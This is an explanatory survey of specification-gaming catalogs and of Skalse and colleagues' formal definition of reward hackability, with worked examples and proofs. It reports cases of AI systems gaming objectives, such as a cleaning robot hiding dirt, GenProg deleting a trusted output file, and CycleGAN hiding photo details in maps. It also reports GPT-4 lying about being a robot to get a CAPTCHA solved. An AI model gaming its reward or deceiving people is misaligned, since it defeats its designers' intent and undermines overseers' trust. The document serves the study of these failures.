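# Catalogs of specification gaming and formal definitions of reward hackability

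## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what counts as gaming a specification

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what the designer intended. Many known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts toward actions that bring more reward. Researchers have kept public lists of such cases since 2018. Since 2022 they have also had formal definitions of when an agent pursuing one reward function can do badly as measured by another. The lists describe incidents in a sentence or two of English, while the definitions apply to mathematical objects, so someone has to describe an incident mathematically before applying a definition to it.

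### The arm that flipped the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt, or episode, lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds. The simplest reward was 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else. With that reward the agent made no progress on the full task, because random movement almost never stacks the bricks.

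The team therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping. The agent got 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 centimeters above the table, which the paper describes as possible only if the arm is holding the brick. But one version used during design measured the brick's height from the wrong reference point, and the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. The paper mentions this only briefly, along with an agent that did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

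The flip became well known through later retellings. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the crowd-sourced master list of such cases, describes a reward for raising that face above a certain threshold. All three accounts agree about the flip but differ slightly on the reward.

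In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three specifications that apply to a case like this. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that fully matches what the designer wants, here a red brick sitting on a blue one. The *design specification* is what the designer writes into the system, here a reward for height. The *revealed specification* is the system's resulting behavior, here flipping the brick. Gaming is a mismatch between the ideal and revealed specifications that the design specification allows.

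Krakovna and colleagues suggest tightening the objective by also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. Those conditions rule out the flip, but they are still a design specification. An arm that held the red brick in place forever would meet them, and whether that counts as stacking depends on what the designer had in mind.

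In the formal literature, the design specification corresponds to a *proxy reward*, the reward function that the system is trained or scored on. The ideal specification corresponds to a *true reward*, the function that would express what the designer wants. Usually nobody has written the true reward down, but test environments are an exception. For example, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small simulated worlds a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended.

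### Decision processes, return and visit counts

The definitions all assume a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time. At each step the agent is in some *state*, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and chooses an *action*. A *transition model* gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward function* assigns a number to the state and action. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

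Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by one more factor of γ for every step of delay, so a run that yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the *return*

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Both the world and the policy may involve chance, so researchers judge a policy π by its *expected return*, the average return over all the runs it could produce. This is usually written J(π).

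There is a second way to get the same number. For each state s and action a, take the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t, multiply by γᵗ, and add up over all steps. The result is the policy's discounted *visit count* for that pair, Fπ(s, a). Every visit at step t contributes γᵗ times R(s, a) to the return, so grouping the contributions by pair gives

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × Fπ(s, a),

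with the sum running over all state-action pairs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build most of their results on this identity, and they include a two-state world small enough to work through by hand.

The states are 0 and 1. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next, and the choice always succeeds. Half the runs start in each state, and γ is 0.5. Suppose the reward is 0 for staying in 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in 1. The four deterministic policies are always go to 0, always stay put, always go to 1, and always switch.

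Under the policy "go to 0", a run that starts in 0 stays there, which gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to "stay in 0". A run that starts in 1 makes one visit to "move from 1 to 0" and then has 1 discounted visit to "stay in 0". Averaging the two runs gives 1.5 visits to "stay in 0" and 0.5 to "move from 1 to 0", so the expected return is 0 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. The returns of the other policies are calculated the same way.

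| Policy | Stay in 0 (pays 0) | Move 0 to 1 (pays 3) | Move 1 to 0 (pays 2) | Stay in 1 (pays 1) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Every row of visit counts adds up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Some papers rescale the counts so that each row adds up to 1. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does this and calls the rescaled counts the *occupancy measure*. In the example, rescaling halves all the returns and changes nothing else.

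The visit counts depend on the policy and the world, not the reward, so expected return is *linear* in the reward. If the reward for staying in 0 rises from 0 to 1, the expected return of "go to 0" rises by 1.5, that of "stay put" rises by 1, and the other two don't change. We can calculate this without simulating the policies again. Much of what Skalse and colleagues prove relies on this linearity. They treat each policy as a fixed point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction in which to measure those points.

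The same is not true of the transition model, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out. Suppose the move from 0 to 1 sometimes fails and leaves the agent in 0, but the agent still receives a reward of 3 for the attempt. The "switch" policy earns 5 if the move never fails and 5.5 if it always fails. If the move fails half the time, the policy earns 5.2 rather than the 5.25 that linear interpolation would give. The gap is small here, but it means proofs about wrong rewards do not automatically carry over to wrong simulators.

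### How a reward function ranks policies

A reward function ranks policies by their expected return. In the example, "switch" ranks first and "go to 1" second, while "go to 0" and "stay put" tie for last. Most of the formal work is concerned with this ranking more than with the sizes of the returns.

Two reward functions are *equivalent* on a set of policies if they rank the policies in the same order, ties included. Doubling every reward in the example and adding 5 changes the four returns to 12, 12, 16 and 20, so the new reward function is equivalent to the old one. A reward function is *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives them all the same expected return. Constant reward functions are trivial, but some non-constant ones are too. For example, if the four moves have rewards of −1, −3, 3 and 1, in the order of the table, all four policies have an expected return of 0.

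That last reward is an example of potential-based shaping. This method assigns each state a number, its potential (here 2 for state 0 and −2 for state 1), and the reward for each transition is γ times the next state's potential, minus the current state's potential. If the potentials average zero over the starting states, adding such a reward to any reward function leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. Two reward functions can therefore differ greatly entry by entry and still give each policy the same expected return. The shaping rewards in the Lego task were not potential-based, and Popov and colleagues warn that a shaping reward typically alters the solution to the problem.

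Both terms depend on which policies are in the set. The original reward in the example is trivial on the set containing only "go to 0" and "stay put", but not once "switch" is added. A proxy that is equivalent to the true reward can do no harm, and a trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to optimize. The interesting pairs are neither equivalent nor trivial. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* when they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

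### Two labels that overlap

"Reward hacking" is an older term in this literature than "specification gaming". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among the accident risks that come from having the wrong objective function. Many writers now use the two terms interchangeably. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) lists both as keywords and credits Krakovna and colleagues with documenting the phenomenon and Skalse and colleagues with formalizing it.

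Still, the labels differ in scope. Specification gaming is a broad, informal category. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification along with the reward, so the category includes a simulated robot that slides along the ground by exploiting faulty physics. They also concede that there is no objective way to separate an undesirable trick from a welcome surprise, such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Krakovna, who maintains the master list, called the category "somewhat vague" in *Specification gaming examples in AI* and reserved it for behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal, which a person has to judge by looking at the behavior.

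In the formal papers, reward hacking means optimizing a proxy reward in a way that scores poorly on the true reward. This definition requires two reward functions, normally in one fixed environment, and doesn't depend on whether the behavior looks like a trick. In Osei's gridworld, for example, a cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward counts the floor cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy ended with a proxy reward of 23 out of a maximum of 24 and a true reward of 0.

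The formal papers differ on what it means to do "badly" on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues raise two difficulties. If the supposed proxy is simply the true reward with its sign reversed, optimizing it is disastrous, but it was never a reasonable proxy, so "hacking" seems the wrong word. And if optimization produces a mediocre result, the definition has to specify how low the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related objection to hackability, that knowing two reward functions are hackable does not reveal whether the trained policy is good, bad or catastrophic.

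*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses another definition, under which reward hacking occurs when the proxy is far above the true reward for at least one state-action pair. This seems hard to defend as a general definition. Adding 100 to every entry of a perfect reward function would meet the condition everywhere, although the new function leads to the same behavior as the old one.

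### What has to be on paper

Before any of the policy-based definitions can return a verdict on a catalogued case, somebody has to write down:

- the states, actions, transition model, starting conditions and discounting;
- the proxy reward, as a function and not just a description;
- the true reward, in the same form;
- the set of policies to compare;
- for some definitions, a baseline that fixes what counts as doing badly.

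The original paper supplies most of the first item for the Lego case. The state includes the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and fingers and the positions of the bricks, an action sets nine velocities, and a physics simulator provides the transitions. Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, so a strict application would still need to divide the continuous quantities into discrete steps.

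The differences between the accounts begin to matter when defining the proxy reward. Suppose one policy flips the brick by step 30 and leaves it there, while another lifts it at step 60 and has it stacked from step 90 to step 150. If the true reward is 1 for every step with the bricks stacked, with no discounting, stacking scores 60 and flipping scores 0. If the proxy gives 1 for every step in which the bottom face is high, as in the master list's version, flipping scores 120 and stacking at most 90, so the proxy reverses the true reward's ranking of the two policies.

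If the proxy instead uses the original paper's rewards, 0.25 per step for a raised brick and 1 per step for a stacked one, and flipping still earns the 0.25, then flipping earns 30 and stacking earns 67.5. Stacking now ranks above flipping on both the proxy and the true reward. The two rankings differ again if the policy set also contains a clumsy stacker that succeeds in one episode out of ten and otherwise does nothing. It averages 6.75 on the proxy, below the flipper's 30, but 6 on the true reward, where the flipper still earns 0.

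## How the catalogs were compiled and what an entry records

Before April 2018, examples of specification gaming were spread across several people's lists. The writer Gwern Branwen kept a section of them on a personal website. Alex Irpan included some in a February 2018 blog post on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning, and Catherine Olsson and Stuart Armstrong also had collections. Joel Lehman and colleagues published theirs as a paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which covers evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many variants of a design, keep the ones that score best and vary those again. Researchers in that field had long swapped stories about evolved designs that surprised their makers, and Lehman's group asked them for these stories. Dharna, Lu and colleagues wrote a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), because the first paper covered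 only one narrow area of AI.

### The master list

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged these collections into one spreadsheet and announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, with a public form for suggesting additions. The list started with 30 entries and gained 20 more through the form by around January 2020. That April, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

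The copy in *Specification Gaming Examples*, stored in April 2024, has 62 entries. The oldest case is from 1983. Just over half of the entries have sources from 2017 to 2019, the years around the launch, and only one has a later source, from 2021. The copy may therefore reflect the list as it stood some years before it was stored. The spread of dates probably has more to do with when people collected examples than with when systems gamed their objectives.

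One column of the spreadsheet credits whoever supplied the example. Fourteen of the 62 entries come from Lehman and colleagues' paper, and ten credit Branwen, alone or with others. Irpan and Olsson have two credits each, and four entries are anonymous submissions through the form. A few people supplied cases from their own work. Peter Vamplew, for example, had built a line-following robot from Lego in 2004. It was rewarded for staying on the track, and it learned to reverse along the straight section when it reached a curve, by alternating left and right turns.

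Krakovna put the submissions into a common format, clarified or shortened some summaries, and decided whether each case was specification gaming or only a surprising solution. This work took about ten hours in total over the list's first couple of years. The criterion for inclusion, stated in the announcement, was that the behavior should clearly be a hack and not just a poor solution.

Some entries fit that test better than others. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, had to fix a sorting program. The evaluation checked only that the output was in sorted order, and GenProg made the program output an empty list. This clearly exploits the check and is not just a poor attempt at sorting. Another entry describes a simulated human skeleton with muscles that learned to run by hopping, diving and making "pigeon jumps", which could just as well be bad running. In a third,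 the program Eurisko won a space-fleet tournament two years in a row, partly by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships. This looks a lot like a welcome surprise, because winning was the objective and Eurisko won within the rules.

The list also includes a text generator that produced obscene text because its programmers had accidentally flipped the sign of its reward. The code rewarded obscene text, so the system didn't exploit a loophole. The entry on a reappearing key in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* includes a note that the supposed flaw may be an intentional feature of the game. Any list built by one curator in a few hours will contain borderline cases, so these entries don't mean the list is careless. But a case's inclusion shows little more than that one informed person thought it belonged there.

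In the first comment under Krakovna's announcement, a reader objects that "gaming" and "hack" suggest that a system knows what its user wants and decides to violate it anyway. The definition doesn't require this, and the spreadsheet has no column for what the system knew. Most of the listed systems were far too simple to know what their users wanted.

### What the columns hold

The 2024 copy has eight columns: title, description, link to a video or picture, authors, original source, link to that source, the person or list that supplied the example, and an accompanying link. There are no separate columns for what the designer wanted or how the system earned its score, so any account of these has to fit in the description, which is usually a sentence or two. The descriptions vary a good deal in how much of this they include.

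| Entry | What the designer wanted | What earned the score | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego stacking | Red block on top of the blue one | Red block's bottom face above a threshold | Flipped the block |
| Program repair - files | Not stated | Output matching a file of trusted output | Deleted the trusted file and output nothing |
| Soccer | Not stated | Touching the ball | Reached the ball and vibrated against it |
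| Boat race | Implied: finishing the race | Not stated | Circled, hitting the same targets |
| Road Runner | Not stated | Not stated | Killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2 |

A reader can fill most of these gaps by guessing. The soccer robot, for example, was presumably supposed to help its team score. But without the original paper, it isn't obvious what the Road Runner agent's reward was, or why dying in level 1 was better for it than losing in level 2.

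The original sources are uneven too. Many are research papers, but the entry about a robot arm that moved the table instead of the block on it comes from a bug report for a software package. The entry about a Roomba that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors on its back, comes from a tweet. Another, about an image classifier that inferred the right labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive, comes from a comment on the website Hacker News. These reports may all be accurate, but a tweet rarely contains enough detail to reconstruct the reward function, and there may be no paper to consult.

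Krakovna has since updated the announcement to thank Vamplew for help with "more structured and informative descriptions", according to a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*. A later version of the spreadsheet appears to split the description into an intended goal, a behavior and a misspecified goal. These fields would fill many of the gaps in the table, though in words rather than as a function.

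The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of incidents. The hide-and-seek entry covers four different exploits by agents in one project. Three entries come from a single 2018 paper on learned rewards for Atari games. One entry describes a general tendency rather than a particular incident, namely that planning programs tend to pick routes through the parts of the world that their learned model gets most wrong.

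### Firsthand accounts in *AI Finds A Way*

Dharna and colleagues, who include both Krakovna and Lehman, chose to collect fewer cases in more detail. Their 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers. They posted a call on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to people who had told them a good story before, for instance at a conference. They asked anyone who knew of a case secondhand to say who could give a firsthand account. Contributors to the 2018 paper had become co-authors, which caused problems, so this time the team credited contributors by name instead and promised them a chance to read the paper before the final version came out.

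Twelve of the collection's 26 anecdotes are in a chapter on reward hacking, which the paper treats as another name for specification gaming. Of the others, six involve large language models and other systems trained on internet-scale data, four are about scientific discovery, and four are about superhuman or otherwise impressive play, including Move 37.

Sixteen of the 26 accounts count as new, though the incidents they describe may already have been known. One of the new accounts concerns CycleGAN, a program that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. It hid the details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, then used the pattern to restore them. That case was already on the master list, as were five others from the reward hacking chapter. Half of the chapter's twelve cases therefore overlap with the older catalog, so the two are not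 independent samples.

The extra detail can still change how a case looks. In 2023 news reports described GPT-4 as hiring a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and lying about being a robot. Dharna and colleagues went back to the evaluators' report and found that researchers had supplied the account for hiring workers, suggested using it, and passed the model's messages along by hand. The model did come up with the lie itself, claiming to have a vision impairment. A two-sentence entry would probably have included the lie but not the researchers' help.

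Firsthand accounts also have limits. In one, an adversary program had to make a robot's task harder by changing the resistance of the robot's joints. The program's reward was the gap between two agents' scores. It apparently learned to tell the agents apart and made the task easier for one than for the other. The researchers never established how it did so, and the paper's explanation is a guess.

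The GPT-4 case is an exception, because Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged safety tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will blackmail someone or trade on inside information. Dharna and colleagues wanted behavior that surprised people who were working on something else. Leaving out staged tests is sensible for a collection about surprise, and it guards against the complaint that the researchers arranged the result. The drawback is that anecdotes rarely show how often a model misbehaves, whereas researchers can measure this by running a staged test many times.

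### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

The twelve reward hacking cases fall into two groups of six. In the first, the reward was wrong, and in the second, the environment let the agent do something its designers hadn't intended. This corresponds roughly to the difference between a bad reward function and a bad transition model. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and two cases from the same project show why.

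The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so instead of finishing these enemies off, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. This example is in the flawed-reward group.

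In other experiments the team trained agents without the extra rewards for damage. Scores rose because the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well for them. The researchers had assumed that the agents were learning to fight. This case is in the flawed-environment group because the researchers fixed it by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues say it would have gone in the other group if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving.

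So the label depends partly on how the researchers happened to fix the problem, and sometimes they changed both the environment and the reward. In the hide-and-seek game, hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight on an unlimited plane, and some picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely. The team enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Anyone who formalizes such a case has to decide where the mistake was, and its catalog heading is weak evidence about that.

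### Who notices, and who writes in

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. One reader of the 2018 announcement valued the list for this reason, as a "proof of concept" to point to in conversation. The catalogs also support the somewhat stronger claim that the problem isn't specific to one training method, which Dharna and colleagues conclude from repeated failures and which seems right. In 1994, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that moved fast by falling over. More than two decades later, a reinforcement learning agent that could redesign its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward to its goal.

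They go further when they write that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. That may be true, but their collection can't show it, because the call was for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Neither catalog records how many systems people trained in the same years without incident, so neither can be used to calculate how often such surprises occur.

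It can be hard to tell how often something happened, even in a single case. The master list's entry on hide-and-seek, quoting the original researchers, describes hiders running away endlessly "in rare cases", while Dharna and colleagues write that hiders would always win with this trick. Neither account gives a figure. They may refer to different versions of the environment, or one may describe how often agents learned the trick and the other how well it worked.

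Someone also has to notice a case before reporting it, and the score alone usually looks like success. The StarCraft researchers discovered the problem only when they looked at the behavior. So did Martin Klissarov and colleagues, who trained agents to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. The agents recorded a 40% success rate, which was unprecedented. When the researchers checked, they saw that the agents stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared as other creatures at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

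Those exploits are obvious to anyone who watches. It's less clear how many would be noticed in a system whose behavior is hard to watch, such as one that sets prices or ranks search results. The master list leans heavily toward games and simulated bodies, and 28 of its 62 entries have a video or picture. The call for *AI Finds A Way* listed "surprise factor" among the qualities sought and invited amusing or worrisome contributions. A dull failure, such as a model that scores slightly too well on its benchmark for reasons nobody looks into, is unlikely to get into either collection.

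The catalogs also miss loopholes that an agent could have used but didn't. Earlier programs had trained in the same NetHack environment without discovering the hallucination trick, and if nobody had built a better program, the reward for finding the Oracle would still look sound. The catalogs exclude flawed rewards that worked well enough, as most shaping rewards that people keep using presumably do. This second gap is more serious for someone checking a formal definition, because nearly all the available cases are positive ones. A definition that classed every imperfect reward as hackable would agree with almost everything on the master list.

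## Testing whether a proxy reward is hackable: the 2022 definition

Write J₁ for expected return under one reward function and J₂ for expected return under another. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and *unhackable* if there are none. The answer depends on the policy set that π and π′ come from. It also depends on the environment, meaning everything in the decision process except the reward. Both inequalities are strict, so ties are harmless. An unhackable proxy may give equal returns to two policies that the true reward separates, or separate two policies that the true reward ties.

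The definition counts any misranked pair of policies, whether or not either is optimal and however unlikely the agent is to learn them. Skalse and colleagues chose this because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through. One of their examples is a simulated running robot that, after researchers tuned its training better, began to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The advantage of such a demanding definition is that an unhackable proxy guarantees that a rise in proxy return never comes with a fall in true return, whatever route training takes through the policy set.

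The paper appeared at NeurIPS as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), and researchers still use its definition. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition for language models, where a policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt and J is the average reward over prompts and responses.

### The cleaning robot

The paper's opening example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the return is the total value of the rooms cleaned. The robot makes a single choice, so it has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms.

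Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, written as [1, 1, 1], and is considering two proxies. One leaves out the kitchen, and the other leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
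| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning only the attic (1) than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0), while the true reward is higher for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (2) than for cleaning only the attic (1).

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable on these eight policies. If one policy beats another on this proxy, it does so by at least 1. The kitchen adds only 1 to the true reward, so the other policy can at most tie on the true reward. For example, the proxy ranks the attic above the kitchen, but the true reward ties them, which does not count as a reversal.

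A proxy can also be unhackable when it ignores differences in value between rooms. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1], so it counts the rooms cleaned, and the true values are [1, 1.5, 2]. The most valuable single room is worth 2, which is less than the least valuable pair at 2.5. The most valuable pair is worth 3.5, which is less than all three rooms at 4.5. Cleaning more rooms therefore always increases the true reward, so the proxy is unhackable.

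If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though doing so now earns less (2.5 against 3). The proxy becomes hackable when the kitchen's value passes 2.5, a threshold no one would guess from looking at the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a proxy can leave out details as long as they matter less in total than each detail that remains. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since [1, 1, 0] is unhackable even though the kitchen matters as much as each of the other rooms. They found no simple rule that covers every case. In general, someone has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, and a house with 20 rooms has more than a million sets.

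Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on the environment. If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, the robot cannot clean both the bedroom and the kitchen, and [1, 0, 0] becomes unhackable. Cleaning any one room is worth 1 to the owner and cleaning none is worth 0, so the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

### Letting the robot randomize

So far the robot has always cleaned the same rooms, but trained agents often choose actions at random according to learned probabilities.

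The proxy [1, 1, 0], with true values of [1, 1, 1], was unhackable on eight policies but is hackable once the robot can randomize. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the attic robot higher, although the kitchen robot has the higher true return.

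The room-counting proxy also fails with true values of [1, 1.5, 2], even though they look safe. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.75.

The problem extends beyond these particular numbers. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy must be best on both and another must be worst on both. For [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0], these policies are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. A policy that cleans everything with probability λ and nothing otherwise has a true return of 3λ and a proxy return of 2λ.

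Always cleaning the kitchen has a true return of 1, which matches the coin toss at λ = 1/3, and a proxy return of 0, which matches at λ = 0. Any λ strictly between these values gives a misranked pair. At λ = 1/6, for instance, the coin-tossing robot has a true return of 0.5, below the kitchen robot's 1, and a proxy return of 1/3, above the kitchen robot's 0. To avoid such pairs, the two matching values of λ must be the same for every policy. Each policy's return is then the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both reward functions, so they rank all policies identically.

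### Theorem 1 and its proof

This argument holds in any environment if the agent can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. But most trained policies are *stationary*, which means they choose each action from the current state alone. Skalse and colleagues use a hallway to show the difference. An agent that tosses a coin once and keeps going left or right will reach one end, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth, which produces quite different visit counts.

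Theorem 1 extends the result to stationary policies. It requires the policy set to contain an *open set*, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. The set of all stationary policies meets this condition. On any such set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards.

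The proof depends on expected return being linear in visit counts. For the cleaning robot, we can more simply picture each policy as a point in a cube whose three coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Deterministic policies are the corners, and randomized policies fill the rest. Policies with the same true return lie on a plane through the cube, and policies with the same proxy return lie on another.

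At the center of the cube, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the true return is 1.5 and the [1, 1, 0] proxy return is 1. The planes of constant true return and constant proxy return through this point are not parallel, so there is a wedge between them where the true return is higher and the proxy return is lower. The point (0.4, 0.5, 0.7) is in this wedge, with a true return of 1.6 and a proxy return of 0.9. There is no wedge if the planes coincide, which happens only when one set of room values is a multiple of the other. If the multiple is negative, the rankings are reversed and the pair is hackable. So with true values of [1, 1, 1], the only unhackable proxies that add up room values are positive multiples such as [2, 2, 2], which are equivalent, and [0, 0, 0], which is trivial.

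The general proof has the same structure, in three steps:

1. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes to the action probabilities in an open set can move the visit counts in every direction that is possible in that environment. The region around the starting policy therefore has no gaps where a wedge could hide.
2. If the two surfaces of equal return through the starting point differ, some nearby policy is in the wedge, and it forms a misranked pair with the starting policy. For unhackable rewards the surfaces must therefore coincide.
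3. Take any two policies in the set with equal true returns, however far apart they are. Shrink the difference between their visit counts until it fits inside the small region. The shrunken difference lies along the shared surface, so it makes no difference to the proxy return, and by linearity neither does the full-sized one. The two reward functions therefore have exactly the same ties. They have no reversals either, so they rank all the policies in the same order.

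*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a different proof of the same theorem, deriving it as a special case of a result that also covers model exploitation, the equivalent problem for inaccurate simulators.

The exception for equivalent rewards is narrow. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: potential-based shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible next states without changing its average for any action. None of these changes lets a designer drop something that matters or round off a value, so the designer still has to get the whole true reward right.

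### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The theorem also holds for two smaller sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues consider these sets to address the objection that many misranked pairs involve policies no competent training method would produce, such as a robot cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing.

One set contains every policy whose return (here, on the proxy) is within some small ε of the best possible. The best possible return on [1, 1, 0] is 2, so let ε be 0.1. One policy in this set always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, and its return is 2 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans all three rooms in 95% of runs and only the bedroom and kitchen in the other 5%. Its return is 1.95 on the proxy and 2.95 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return by 0.05 but lowers the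 true return by almost a third.

The other set contains every nearly deterministic policy, meaning one that gives some action in each state a probability of at least, say, 0.9. This includes always cleaning the kitchen. It also includes doing nothing 90% of the time and cleaning the attic the other 10%, which has a return of 0.1 on both rewards. The proxy ranks the second policy above the first, 0.1 to 0, even though the second policy's true return is a tenth of the first's.

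The theorem applies to both sets because a policy in either one can still be adjusted slightly in every direction. Joar Skalse notes in a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that it also applies to the set of policies close to a given base policy. Keeping an agent near a trusted policy therefore doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, but it does limit the damage, since policies that are close enough have nearly the same true return.

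### Finite policy sets and the 2026 correction

Finite policy sets are different because their policies can't be adjusted by small amounts. One example is the set of all deterministic policies, at least in the finite environments that Skalse and colleagues study. They prove in Theorem 2 that if at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, then for any reward function there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

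The proof gradually changes the reward function into its opposite and stops the first time that two differently ranked policies tie. For the cleaning robot, the reward function starts at [1, 1, 1] and the kitchen's value gradually falls. At [1, 1, 0.5], the proxy still ranks cleaning the bedroom and kitchen above cleaning the attic, by 1.5 to 1. At [1, 1, 0], the two tie for the first time. This proxy, which leaves out the kitchen, is on the boundary, because any lower value would penalize cleaning the kitchen, reverse the ranking and make the proxy hackable.

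*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. Suppose the policy set contains only "clean everything" and "clean nothing". A reward function can rank either policy above the other or tie them, so any proxy is either trivial, hackable, or equivalent to the true reward. Adding a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two policies doesn't satisfy the condition, because its visit counts lie on the line between theirs.

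The original proof assumed that a gradual change in the reward function could always avoid the trivial reward functions. This assumption fails when all the policies are on a line, because if any two of them tie, they all tie. If three policies are not on a line, a reward function has to meet two separate conditions to be trivial, so a gradual change can always avoid the trivial ones. The 2026 paper calls the mistake a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions intact. That seems right, because the set of all deterministic policies isn't usually on a line.

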